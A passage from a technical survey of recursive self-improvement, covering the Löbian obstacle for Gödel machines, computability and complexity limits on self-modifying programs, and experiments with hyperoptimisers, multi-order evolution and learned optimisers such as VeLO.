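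Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied this problem in agents that approve the construction of very similar successors, and named it the Löbian obstacle. Suppose a rewrite would slightly alter a Gödel machine's proof searcher. The new version will also rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. To count those later rewrites as benefits, the old version has to infer "this rewrite will be useful" from "the new version will have proved that this rewrite is useful". If the two versions use the same axioms, Löb's theorem rules out making this inference in general.

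This makes one of Schmidhuber's examples look harder than he suggests. He writes that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine of the proof searcher is worthwhile, since the rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's life. But a faster searcher mainly makes later rewrites happen sooner, which raises utility only if those rewrites are good, so the proof seems to need the same forbidden step. A rewrite that improves only the problem solver should be easier to justify, at least when the same later rewrites would follow with or without it.

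The Löbian obstacle is consistent with the optimality theorem, which applies only once a proof exists. But it suggests that proofs will be hardest to find for changes to the improver, which are the changes that recursive self-improvement depends on. Collapsing the meta-levels lets one proof replace a separate test at every level, but that proof also has to justify trust in all the later proofs.

A stronger formal system can prove that a weaker one is trustworthy, so a machine could approve successors with weaker and weaker axioms. But it could do this only a limited number of times, and each version could prove less than the last.

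Probabilistic reasoning may offer a better solution because, as Stuart Armstrong observed, Löb's theorem does not hold for it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this observation. It considers agents that follow updateless decision theory, which chooses the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before knowing its situation. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour and payoff without it. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

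Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because one calculation settles everything in advance and no earlier version has to trust a later one. They prove a similar result for an agent that chooses one action at a time, but only by assuming that the agent's own choices never fail to coordinate. They call this assumption bold and unjustifiable, and describe all their results as mathematical sketches. The results also concern stability and have little to do with faster improvement. A self-modification in their model changes what the agent will do in some situation but does not make it compute faster or better, so the agent has little to gain from one.

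It is unclear how much the obstacle matters for systems that never rely on proof. In the online discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a defender of the research conceded that its value for building safe AI was "neither obvious nor certain", and that builders might solve the problem as a side effect of other work.

### Describing a real environment

The axioms also have to cover the world outside the machine. If a rewrite lets the network that sorts photographs of birds perform the same calculations with half as many instructions, a proof that its answers stay the same can rely on the hardware axioms. But the value of a rewrite that installs a new learning rule, one that should need fewer examples of mushrooms, depends on what photographs of mushrooms are like. The laws of probability do not settle this, so somebody has to supply assumptions about the photographs that are true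 and strong enough to support a proof.

Schmidhuber's environment axioms can be as weak as "some computable process produces the inputs" or as strong as a complete forecast of every input. Weak axioms are more likely to be true, but fewer useful theorems follow from them. Proof is compatible with uncertainty about the real world. As Schmidhuber points out, researchers already prove many theorems about learning in random environments, and a machine could use the same axioms and add its own observations to a proof. But the researchers' theorems hold under stated assumptions, and it is still difficult to choose assumptions that fit a particular environment. More of the provable rewrites will therefore probably speed up existing calculations than improve how the machine learns.

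Schmidhuber also gives an example of an easy proof. A machine can earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever over and over, but its initial problem solver goes through an extremely long set-up phase. Given suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should interrupt the set-up and press the lever. The gain is huge because the initial problem solver was so unsuitable, and almost nothing is left to improve afterwards.

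### Steunebrink's implementation

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber took up the practical problem of building a Gödel machine in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011) and continued in *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* (2012). By October 2013, Steunebrink had written Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change its own source code, its variables and the list of calls it is in the middle of executing. Sleight divides a program's execution into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two, so a program on an ordinary desktop computer has about 50 million chances per second to inspect itself.

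Sleight also avoids an infinite regress of interpreters. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, and some earlier languages let a program inspect the interpreter that was running it, the interpreter running that one, and so on up a "reflective tower". Sleight instead has what Steunebrink calls a "reflective bungalow", with a single interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. To go up a level, it takes a state off the stack and runs the interpreter from there. To go down, it puts the current state on the stack.

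Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that the technical problem of self-inspection at any time could be considered solved, but the proof part was still unfinished. He was writing a description of how Sleight executes programs, in a form that a program inside Sleight could reason about, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. Automated theorem provers are also usually designed for subjects that don't change during a proof, whereas the subject in a Gödel machine is running code that includes the prover.

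Steunebrink reported no rewrite that the system had proved useful and carried out, so the project does not show how much such rewrites gain or how often they occur. As a hedge, he was also working on a system that would grow with human teaching and correction. Later language-model agents named after the Gödel machine replace proofs with benchmark tests.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give a formal account of self-improving programs that includes the Gödel machine as a special case. They start from the work of the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied machines that build other machines in the 1940s. He thought that a machine below some critical size could build only simpler machines, but that a larger one could build machines at least as complex as itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture that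 AI has a similar threshold, below which a system's self-improvement stalls or degrades. A system above the threshold has introspection, meaning that it can simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults, and it can keep improving.

Their construction uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, by which a program can obtain and use its own source code. A program e reads its source, simulates itself for at most T steps, evaluates the result and produces a successor:

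e′ = M(V(f_T(e)))

Here f_T is the simulator, V the evaluator and M the procedure that modifies the code. The successor then does the same.

The main theorem states that such a program can reach any source code in a finite number of steps, and that every part of it can change. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that works through all possible strings in order until it reaches the desired code, which the program then installs. For a target of 1,000 binary digits, about 10³⁰¹ shorter strings come first. Under the definitions, however, the evaluator and modifier stored in a program determine its successor, so each program follows a single path, and a program whose modifier always returns the code unchanged can never reach any other code. The proof shows what suitably chosen evaluators and modifiers could reach, but not that a given program will get there or that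 the steps along the way are improvements.

A second theorem is the converse. If a finite system receives no outside copy of its code and can make any chosen edit to any part of itself, it must contain a complete description of itself and a way to read that description. This is plausible, but the condition is strict. A system that can edit only its learning rule and memory doesn't meet it, and might still improve for a long time.

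With a proof checker as V and a proof searcher as M, the program makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine, and the global optimality theorem applies to it too. That theorem gives no information about the number, size or speed of the rewrites. For the general case, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use Rice's theorem to show that no evaluator can correctly identify every improvement.

Judging each successor only on its simulated behaviour over T steps, without requiring a proof that it will always be trustworthy, avoids Rice's theorem and the Löbian obstacle. This makes evaluation possible, but a short simulation may miss gains that appear slowly, such as those from the weak higher levels in the worked model.

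The threshold remains a conjecture. Its more exact form is that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with the introspective structure, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang add that having this structure does not guarantee better performance. They have no scale for measuring introspection, and they leave open whether the transition would be sharp or gradual. They review existing experiments and conclude that language models have partial and unreliable knowledge of their own workings, which they call quasi-introspection, but they do not present the review as a test of the theory. Testing whether more introspection keeps improvement going would require comparing systems that differ in introspection but have the same resources, over many rounds. Schmidhuber's 1994 policy improved itself without ever simulating itself, so some self-improvement is possible without introspection.

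## How much there is to learn at higher levels

A Gödel machine needs true assumptions about its environment before it can prove that a new learning rule will help. A learner without such assumptions must learn from experience which rules work, so its progress depends on how much evidence it gets at each level. An old result in statistics suggests that it gets less evidence at higher levels.

### Less information further up

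Goel and DeGroot (1981), in *Information About Hyperparameters in Hierarchical Models*, studied models in which one set of unknown numbers produces the data, a second set governs the first, a third governs the second, and so on. They showed that, on a range of measures, data carry less information about the numbers at higher levels. Those levels affect the data only through the lower ones, and each step adds uncertainty.

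As a small example, suppose every task is to estimate one number, θ, from observations that equal θ plus random noise with a variance of 1. The values of θ within a family of tasks vary around a shared value φ with a variance of 1, and the values of φ for different families vary around ψ, also with a variance of 1. A base learner estimates θ, a meta-learner estimates φ, and a meta-meta-learner estimates ψ.

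Fisher information measures how precisely data can pin down a parameter. In this example it is 1 divided by the variance of the best estimate, so an information of 100 means a typical error of 0.1, and an information of 1 means a typical error of 1. With 100 observations of one task, their average differs from θ with a variance of 1/100, which gives an information of 100. The same average differs from φ with a variance of 1.01, because θ itself lies some way from φ, so the information on φ is only 0.99. One level further up, the variance is 2.01 and the information is 0.50. In general, n observations of a single task give a parameter k levels above it an information of

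1 / (k + 1/n)

A million observations of the same task would raise the information on θ to a million, but the information on φ would still be just under 1, because the learner would have seen only one example of a task from that family. To learn more about φ, it needs more tasks. With 100 tasks of 100 observations each, the information on φ is 99. But all these tasks belong to one family, so the information on ψ is only 0.99, and the learner needs tasks from more families to raise it above 1.

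### The blessing of abstraction

The example looks quite different if the learner spreads the same 100 observations more widely.

| Observations | On each θ, from its own task | On each φ, from its own family | On ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of one task | 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 1 on each of 100 tasks in one family | 1 | 50 | 0.98 |
| 1 on one task in each of 100 families | 1 | 0.5 | 33 |
| 100 on each of 100 tasks in one family | 100 | 99 | 0.99 |

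In the second row, the information on the shared parameter φ is 50, while each task's own data give an information of only 1 on that task. The learner can therefore have a good idea of what the tasks have in common before it knows much about any one of them. The same is true of ψ, two levels up, in the third row. Information declines fairly gently at higher levels. When spread in the best way for each level, 100 observations give an information of 100 on θ, 50 on φ and 33 on ψ, and would give 25 on a parameter one level above ψ.

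None of this contradicts Goel and DeGroot, who compare each level as a whole with the level above it. If φ has a prior variance of 1, the 100 observations in the second row carry about 2.8 bits about φ and 1.0 bit about any single θ, but 52.8 bits about all the θs together. The observations therefore still carry more information about the lower level as a whole, but that information is spread across 100 parameters.

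Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning a Theory of Causality*, call this effect the blessing of abstraction. They simulated a learner that watches many small systems, each with four variables that switch on and off. For each system, the learner has to work out which of 543 possible diagrams shows how the variables influence each other. It also has to choose, from 691 candidates, a general theory of causes that applies to all the systems. The correct theory includes the idea of an intervention, a variable that nothing else in the system affects and that affects at most one other.

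With 50 systems, the learner found the correct theory in most runs after fewer than 30 samples per system, before it had found most of the individual diagrams. By about 60 samples per system, it identified the diagrams as well as a learner that had the correct theory built in. The theory was easier to find because every system provided evidence about it, even though there were slightly more possible theories than diagrams. When Goodman and colleagues varied the number of systems but kept the total number of samples equal, learning was very slow with five systems, but with 500 it caught up with the other conditions after only three samples per system.

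The blessing also depended on what the learner could observe. In the main simulation, one feature marked which variables were interventions. Without any useful feature, the learner took extremely long to learn what an intervention is, but it learned quickly even when features picked out only half of the interventions. A meta-learner that receives one final score per training run could have the same problem if the score doesn't show which part of the learning rule was responsible.

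These simulations also favour the higher level in other ways. The correct theory was always among the candidates, and the data came from systems that obeyed it. The learner compared every theory with every diagram by brute force, and the results measure the number of samples it used but not the computation. The results therefore show how much an ideal learner could extract from the evidence, which is more than a real one would manage.

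A higher level can learn quickly when it has many separate examples at the level just below it, when those examples share something, and when the shared part has visible effects. Information becomes scarce when most of the data come from a few tasks or a few families of tasks, which is probably the usual situation at higher levels. Another thousand photographs are easy to collect, but another thousand classification tasks are harder, and it is not obvious where anyone would find a thousand families as different as pictures, speech and board games.

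### What the information is worth

Knowing an upper parameter precisely may still help little. In the Gaussian example, suppose the learner must reach an information of 10 on a new task. It needs ten observations if it starts from nothing and nine if it knows φ exactly. Tasks vary around φ as much as single observations vary around θ, so knowing φ provides only as much information as one observation. Leaving aside the effort of learning φ, the return to the first level of learning to learn is 10/9, or about 1.1.

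Knowing φ is more valuable when tasks are more alike. If the tasks' variance around φ is 1/8, knowing φ is worth eight observations. The learner then needs only two more, and the return is 5.

A second level adds less here. Suppose the learner meets a new family and knows ψ exactly, but not the family's φ. With a variance of 1 between families, knowing ψ is worth 0.89 observations on the first task, so the learner still needs ten whole observations. By the end of that task, those observations have given it an information of 4.4 on φ, compared with 1 from knowing ψ, so less than one task's worth of experience replaces everything the second level could have supplied.

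But if families are also very alike, with a variance of 1/100 between them, knowing ψ is worth 7.4 observations on the first task, and the learner needs only three more. Whether returns diminish therefore depends on how similar things are at each level. In the worked model of a tower with weakening levels, each level had, by assumption, a tenth of the strength of the one below. In this example, that strength would come from the variances, which need not increase at higher levels.

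The statistical argument also covers only what a learner can find out about its tasks. A change to a learning procedure can help without providing any new information about them, for example by making the same calculation faster. Arguments from the theory of computation apply to such improvements too.

### How much a program can add to itself

In 2008 Matt Mahoney tried to define recursive self-improvement exactly. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* summarises his definition as a program P₁ that writes P₂, which writes P₃, and so on without end, with each program doing better than the last at the same numerical goal. Mahoney also proved a limit on this process. The Kolmogorov complexity of the nth program, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it, grows no faster than log n.

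Reproducing the millionth program requires only P₁ and an instruction to repeat the rewriting step until program number 1,000,000 appears. Apart from some small terms, that adds only the number itself, which takes 20 bits. For the billionth program, the number takes 30 bits. Yampolskiy concludes that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice.

The bound assumes that no information comes in from outside. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a message in which Mahoney includes this condition in his definition of self-improvement, which excludes machine learning and human education, among other things. Almost all the learners described so far receive photographs, text or rewards as they learn, so the bound does not apply to them. Mahoney also acknowledges that, under the definitions in his draft, a program that rewrites itself is no different from a simple program that would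 produce better output if it had more time.

Even for a closed system, complexity is a poor measure of ability. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Complexity and Intelligence* with a computer program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner. By this measure, the winner is no more complex than the program, however sophisticated its biology. A few million random changes to its genes would make it far more complex and almost certainly worse.

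A better argument for a limit is that a program that can predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity must itself be highly complex, as the post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* accepts. A closed system therefore cannot become a universal predictor of arbitrarily complex things. But this limit applies to what a predictor can eventually achieve across all possible sequences. It does not rule out large improvements in speed, or in predicting the much smaller range of sequences that a learner is likely to meet.

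The complexity bound doesn't account for speed. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) distinguishes the length of a description from computational depth, the least work needed to get from a nearly shortest description to the result. For example, a table of the best move in every chess endgame with a few pieces has a short description, because a short program can generate it. Generating the table takes a lot of work, but a player who already has it can use it immediately.

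In a simpler example from the same paper, a program receives a string of bits one at a time and must report after each bit whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. Starting again each time takes n + 1 steps for n bits. If the program stores only its last answer and its place in the string, each round takes two steps. Over 100 rounds, the total falls from 5,150 steps to 200. However, each round still takes two steps, so the program benefits from its past work without getting better at improving. Sunehag's stricter test for recursive gain requires a successor to need less work than its predecessor for the next comparable improvement.

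### A limit on which problems are solvable

Yampolskiy also offers a proof by contradiction that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem, then modifies itself and solves it. The modification was part of the program's own activity, so the program could solve the problem after all. The proof leaves out the practical difference between a program that can answer now and one that could answer after years of rewriting itself.

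*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* makes the sound part of the argument precise. Let A be everything a system can consult for answers, such as a database or a teacher, and let C(A) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some program could decide with access to A. The main theorem covers a system that revises its solver, evaluator and improver any number of times, with any finite number of meta-levels. If each revision is a computation that uses only A, one program with access to A can simulate the entire process. So if the process always ends with the right answer to a problem, that problem was in C(A) from the beginning.

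This limit applies however clever the system becomes, as the Gödelian limits on proof do. For instance, no amount of revision will let a program decide, for every possible program, whether it eventually halts. But "resources" here means sources of answers. The theorem does not restrict time or memory, so C(A) includes problems that every known program would need longer than the age of the universe to solve. The paper's example of progress inside a fixed class is a system that keeps adding answers to a lookup table, so the range of questions it can answer quickly grows without limit.

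The paper also reports an experiment measuring gains inside a fixed class. A learner had to identify a hidden rule based on 12 binary features by asking a teacher 12 questions. The order of the questions did not affect how many it needed, but a good order made the answers to more of the likely inputs certain before the last question. Halfway through each series, the likely inputs changed. The table gives the average share of inputs with certain answers after the change.

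| Method of choosing questions | Share with certain answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Program fixed before the change | 9.4 |
| Program that searches for a new order from scratch | 45.5 |
| Program that inherits its past revisions and revises itself again | 49.7 |
| Simple greedy rule applied to the current inputs | 53.2 |

The self-revising program did much better than a frozen one, although the class of solvable problems never changed. The greedy rule did better still, and it examined about 65 times fewer sample inputs per problem. A frozen copy of the learner is therefore sometimes a weak baseline. But this task is tiny, and a good fixed rule for it was easy to write. For harder tasks, nobody may know such a rule.

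### Problems with no fastest program

A theorem that Manuel Blum proved in 1967 seems to point the other way. It shows that some computable problems have no fastest program. For any speed-up we specify, there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by at least that much on all but a finite number of inputs. If we choose an exponential speed-up, a program that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps on a large input can be replaced by one that takes at most 100. The faster program can be replaced by a still faster one, and so on without end.

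A self-improving program working on such a problem would never run out of possible improvements, and by this measure they wouldn't get smaller. But it may have no way to find them, because Blum later proved that no general procedure can turn a given program into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs. The improvements may also make no difference in practice, because the finitely many exceptions may include every input anyone will ever use. The number of steps a program takes on any particular input can't keep falling forever, because it is a whole number.

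Sunehag applies the same kind of counting to self-improvement. If a system needs w₀ steps to produce an improvement of a given size, later versions can reduce that number at most w₀ − 1 times. A system that starts at 1,000 steps could remove one step up to 999 times, but could halve the total at most nine times. A longer run of recursive gains would have to involve larger improvements or different information. For a task that now takes 10²⁰ steps, this limit is too remote to matter much in practice.

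An endless series of improvements can also add up to very little. *Analysis of Algorithms and Partial Algorithms* (2016) considers algorithms that earn a reward for each answer, with smaller rewards for later answers. It leaves open whether every problem has a best algorithm or whether the scores may approach a limit that no algorithm reaches, much as in Blum's theorem. If the limit were 100 and the present score 90, infinitely many improvements would add at most 10 points in total.

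### Why these results do not fix a rate

Each theorem leaves out something that affects the rate of progress. Mahoney's bound measures description length in bits, but a program can become much faster without a longer description. The result about C(A) divides problems into solvable and unsolvable ones but doesn't cover how long a solution takes. Blum's theorem deals with time, but only for specially constructed problems and sufficiently large inputs, and it provides no method for finding the faster programs.

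All of them also hold for slow and fast improvers alike. Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, defined one class of self-improving systems, in which programs create programs that are better at creating programs. In simulations of a restricted version, the running time grew with the logarithm of the number of possible programs. At that rate, going from a million candidates to a billion would make the search only about one and a half times as long, while testing candidates one by one would take a thousand times as long. Logarithmic growth is favorable here but unfavorable in Mahoney's bound, because Wang measures the time a search takes and Mahoney measures the information it adds. Wang's result comes from a simplified setting, but it shows that very efficient self-improvement is possible in principle.

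Worst-case results can be too pessimistic for learners. Yampolskiy notes that, for some classes of problem, having the solution to one instance does not make a slightly different instance any easier in the worst case. But a meta-learner only needs its next tasks to resemble its earlier ones, and whether they do again depends on the environment.

Progress per unit of work differs from progress per year. Sunehag divides a project into human work and machine work, and if both can proceed at the same time throughout, the slower one determines how long the project takes. Suppose an improvement needs 1,000 hours of each, and a laboratory can provide 10 hours of human work and 100 hours of machine work every hour. The project takes 100 hours because the human work is slower. If the next improvement needs only 500 human hours but 5,000 machine hours, it takes 50 hours, half the time for nearly three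 times the total work. Improvements can therefore require more work and still come faster, as long as enough machine time is available.

### Deciding how to decide

Without a theorem for predicting how much the next level will add, a system has to decide for itself whether to work on that level. Making this decision takes resources too, so it could first decide how much effort to spend on deciding, and so on. *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (Lipman, 1991) models this regress for a person with limited ability to calculate and shows that, under certain conditions, it has a well-defined limit, so a single choice can represent the entire sequence. Similarly, one self-referential number could replace all the levels of the unlimited tower in the worked model.

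The calculation can be long even when the limit is well defined, and a real learner has to stop at some level. In some cases it can stop early without losing much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad learning rate wastes 2,000 steps of training. Searching for a better one takes 400 steps and still leaves 100 wasted, so a perfect search method could save at most 500. If choosing a search method takes 50 steps and leaves 20 avoidable steps, a further level could save at most 70. A level is not worth adding if it would take more steps than it could save, even working perfectly.

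The amounts at stake shrink in this example because each decision uses far fewer resources than the problem it deals with, but this need not be true in general. As in the earlier break-even example, it may also be worth putting more resources into choosing a search method that will serve many training runs.

Deciding is harder when these amounts are unknown. Yampolskiy mentions a problem raised by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, which is that a system has no higher module to judge changes to its top level. The usual substitute is to stop when the results no longer improve, but this can be misleading. In another experiment in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, one rule ended the learner's lessons once its predictions had stopped changing. In one condition, the learner's error was still above the 2 per cent limit in 193 of 600 trials.

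The same paper gives a theoretical reason why no rule of this kind can always be right. A procedure could start with the answer that a given program will run forever, and change that answer if the program halts. It would change its answer at most once and always end up correct, but there is no general method for determining when an answer of "forever" is final. Likewise, there is no general method for determining whether a self-improving system that has stopped improving has reached its limit or is a long way from its next improvement. Schmidhuber's maze system went through a long period without improvement when its inputs were unreliable, and then improved quickly.

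## Experiments with second and third levels in optimisers

Since no theorem determines how much another level adds, researchers have to measure it. Optimisers are convenient for this because they are short procedures with a few settings, their results on standard tasks are easy to score, and a second optimiser can adjust their settings or replace their formulas.

### Gradient descent on the step size

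In ordinary gradient descent, a person chooses the step size α. *Gradient Descent* describes optimisers that adjust α by gradient descent too. For the simplest of them, the rule at step i is

αᵢ₊₁ = αᵢ + κ(gᵢ · gᵢ₋₁)

wᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ − αᵢ₊₁gᵢ

Here w is the weights, gᵢ is the gradient at step i, and κ is the step size for updating the step size α. The dot product is positive when two successive gradients point in similar directions. A longer previous step would then have reduced the error further, so α rises. When the gradients point in opposite directions, the previous step went too far, so α falls.

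Suppose a model has a single weight w and its error is w². With a fixed step size of 0.01, four steps take the weight from 10 to 9.22. With κ = 0.0001, the step size rises to 0.11 over the same four steps and the weight falls to 5.74.

Another optimiser can adjust κ in the same way, raising it when successive corrections to α have the same sign, and another can adjust that optimiser's step size. Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients, removes the need to derive the formula for each level by hand. Ordinary gradient descent is level 0, the rule for α is level 1, and the rule for κ is level 2.

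The researchers tested level 1 on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. RMSprop, in the table, is another standard optimiser.

| How the step size was set | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.01 | 8.99 |
| Starts at 0.01, adjusted by gradient descent | 4.81 |
| Starts at 0.01, adjusted by RMSprop | 4.52 |
| Fixed at 0.592, the value RMSprop had reached | 2.52 |

Level 1 roughly halves the error, but a plain optimiser that starts with the step size RMSprop found does much better. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from moving away from a poor initial step size, which takes up part of the adaptive run's training. However, when gradient descent adjusted the step size, the final value was 0.0769, and fixing the step size at that value gave an error of 5.44 per cent, slightly worse than the adaptive run.

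The gain disappears when the initial setting is good. On a network that predicts the next character in Tolstoy's prose, an expert's fixed step size gave a perplexity of 5.27, and adding level 1 gave 5.41, a difference well within the reported variation. When the initial step size was 20 times too small, level 1 reduced the perplexity from 8.71 to 6.51.

In the largest test, the researchers retrained a big image-recognition network on a new set of pictures. With an initial step size of 10⁻⁶, the plain optimiser still had an error of 91.5 per cent, while adding one level reduced the error to 11 per cent. One added level also worked from 10⁻⁴, and two added levels could make significant progress from 10⁻². Adding levels thus widens the range of initial settings that work, but the experiments don't clearly show that it lowers the best achievable error.

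Each level adds only 1 or 2 per cent to the running time, so this saves time for someone who would otherwise try ten step sizes in separate runs. For someone who already knows a good step size, R₂ is probably close to 1.

The stacks also diverged on anything larger than the digit network if the upper levels began with step sizes that were too large. The researchers therefore gave each level a smaller initial value than the one below, and used one set of values when α started low and another when it started high. Some of the robustness therefore depends on values they chose by hand. A stack also cannot recover when α starts far too high, because training breaks down before the upper levels have had time to adjust.

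### Evolution with several orders of parameter

Lu and colleagues used selection instead of gradients. In their theorem, an individual is a list of numbers from its fitness, x₀, up to xₙ. Each generation, every number grows by the number above it plus random noise, as in the tower of the worked model, and the k fittest individuals reproduce. The theorem states that if k is greater than 1, raising xₙ slightly in one individual increases its expected number of descendants n + 1 generations later. If only the fittest individual survives each generation, raising xₙ makes no difference for any n above 1.

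The proof depends on the delay before a change to x₂ affects fitness. The change affects x₁ in the next generation and fitness in the one after that. If only one individual survives selection, the whole population descends from it after the first round, so the lineage with the better x₂ has by then taken over or died out for reasons unrelated to x₂.

With two or more survivors, several lineages can last until the change affects fitness. Every descendant of the altered individual is then fitter by δ, while its rivals are as they would have been anyway, so the lineage cannot do worse than it would have without the change. It can do better, for example when the noise would otherwise have put exactly k rivals above the lineage's best member, each by less than δ, and all the others below it. The lineage would then have died out, but the extra δ lets its best member survive. Since this has some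 chance of happening, the change raises the average number of descendants.

The theorem therefore shows that selection favours improvements at any order, but not how strongly, because the chance of such a close contest could be tiny. A larger xₙ also never does harm in this setting.

Lu and colleagues then tested evolution on a forecasting task, in which x₀ has to follow a moving target. They used a population of 16,384 with 1,024 survivors, ran it for 4,096 generations, and tuned the amount of noise in each experiment. An individual of order 1 inherits a prediction and a rate of change, order 2 adds a rate of change for that rate, and so on. The table gives the average error.

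| Target | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.00037 | 0.0094 | 0.050 |
| t² | 7.5 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| sin(t) | 0.0010 | 0.00094 | 0.012 |
| sin(t sin(t)) | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Order 3 helps less than order 2. On t², order 2 cuts the error by a factor of 9.7 and order 3 by a factor of 1.4. On the most irregular target, sin(t sin(t)), the factors are much closer, at 2.2 and 1.9. On the plain sine wave, order 2 makes almost no difference and order 3 makes the error about 13 times as large. On the straight line, both increase the error. A straight line has a constant rate of change, so one rate is enough, and the numbers above it mostly pass their random mutations down to the prediction.

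It is also debatable whether these gains come from learning to learn. Left alone, an individual of order 2 traces a parabola, so a higher order improves the formula for extrapolating a curve as well as the way of adapting. On t², which is a parabola, the better formula alone could explain much of the gain from order 2.

The self-referential version, in which the top number doubles every generation, suits a task that rewards unlimited growth. A sine wave would be harder, because following it requires a rate that rises and falls. Lu and colleagues report forecasting results only for orders 0 to 3.

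### Optimisers that train optimisers

A learned optimiser replaces the whole update formula with a small neural network that takes in gradients and other information about the training run and outputs the change to each weight. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained one on about 6,000 tasks. The learned optimiser was the base learner, and Adam, at level 1, adjusted the optimiser's weights according to how well it trained other networks.

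The table shows average losses on new tasks, measured on a common scale, so lower is better. A trial is one complete training run with one choice of settings.

| Optimiser | Trials per task | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, one learning rate for all tasks | 1 | 0.262 |
| Adam, best learning rate for each task | 14 | 0.152 |
| Learned optimiser | 1 | 0.113 |
| Best of a ready-made list of settings | 10 | 0.086 |
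| Best of a longer list | 1,000 | 0.043 |

The learned optimiser beat Adam without any tuning, but ten runs with a good list of settings did better on average. Its training took around 5,000 years of processor time, spread over about 60,000 cores for a month.

The researchers then used the finished optimiser in place of Adam to train new learned optimisers from random weights. This task differed from everything in its own training, but it did about as well as a tuned Adam for the first 10,000 updates. When training went on for longer, the new optimisers got worse, probably because the learned optimiser had itself been trained only on runs of around 10,000 steps. It also made no progress without a limit on gradient size that the researchers had set for Adam. So although the learned optimiser beat Adam at level 0, it gave no clear speed-up at level 1.

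Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) removed Adam from the process in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*. They started with ten learned optimisers with random weights and had them train one another. About every three hours, a program compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, together with the optimiser that had been training it. Half the time, it then assigned a different trainer at random. This selection procedure is fixed and forms the top level of the system, level 2.

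At first the optimisers diverged or learned slowly, as expected when random networks train random networks. After several days, they were about as good as Adam with a single learning rate for all tasks. Because they were now better trainers too, the population improved faster. By the end of the ten-day run, the best outperformed Adam with a separately tuned learning rate for each task, at least on the kinds of task used in training.

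This is an example of an improver that improves itself, but it is hard to say how strong the feedback was. Metz and colleagues describe the acceleration but do not quantify it, and they mention no point at which progress levelled off. They compare the optimisers with Adam at training ordinary networks, which does not show how quickly Adam would have trained the same population. Learning curves can also start slowly and then steepen without any self-improvement. To measure the feedback, one could copy the population on, say, the fifth day, freeze the trainers in the copy, and compare the two populations from then on.

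The run used 500,000 cores for ten days, or about 13,700 core-years, nearly three times as much as the 2020 optimiser. This kind of feedback should also weaken eventually, because even a perfect trainer would have to work with noisy estimates of which changes help, and could not produce an optimiser better than the best one the network's design allows.

### More resources for one level

The next big project, VeLO (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), put its resources into one very large outer loop. VeLO is a learned optimiser that took about 4,000 TPU-months to train (a TPU is a Google chip for machine learning), and its training tasks included other learned optimisers. On a benchmark of 83 small tasks, it needed fewer steps than Adam with a tuned learning rate on every task. It was more than 4 times as fast on about half of the tasks and more than 16 times as fast on 14 per cent.

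The break-even calculation from the worked model gives an idea of how often people would have to use VeLO for it to save as much chip time as its training took. Four thousand months is about 2.9 million hours. If VeLO cuts a one-hour run to 15 minutes on a similar chip, it has to do so on 3.9 million runs to save that much time. If each user would otherwise have tried 15 learning rates, as in the comparison with Adam, the number drops to about 200,000 tasks.

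These figures assume that the speed-up carries over to the tasks people care about, which *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) disputes. The paper also points out that VeLO users must specify the total number of training steps in advance, because the optimiser's behaviour depends on how much of the run is left. They do not, however, have to choose a learning rate. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata, 2023) found that problems with stability and generalisation still limited the practical use of learned optimisers.

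The outer loop has since come to need much less compute, as the lightweight learned optimiser of 2026 in the worked model shows. This makes level 1 easier to justify but is little evidence for or against level 2.

### Benefits that arrive late

Scoring a learned optimiser requires training a network with it, and complete training runs take a lot of computing. In 2020, Metz and colleagues therefore began by scoring their optimiser on stretches of 240 to 360 steps, although they wanted it to work over 10,000. This leads to an error they call truncation bias, where the optimiser that looks best over a short stretch may not be the best over the whole run.

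In an invented example, the loss after t steps is 1.5 + 10 × 0.99ᵗ with a large learning rate and 0.1 + 10 × 0.999ᵗ with a small one. With the large rate, the loss falls fast, but the big steps keep the weights jittering, which adds 1.5 to the loss throughout.

| Steps | Large learning rate | Small learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3.8 |

A meta-learner that looks only ten steps ahead will choose the small rate every time, and after 1,000 steps the loss will be more than double what it could have been. More feedback of the same kind would only reinforce the wrong choice.

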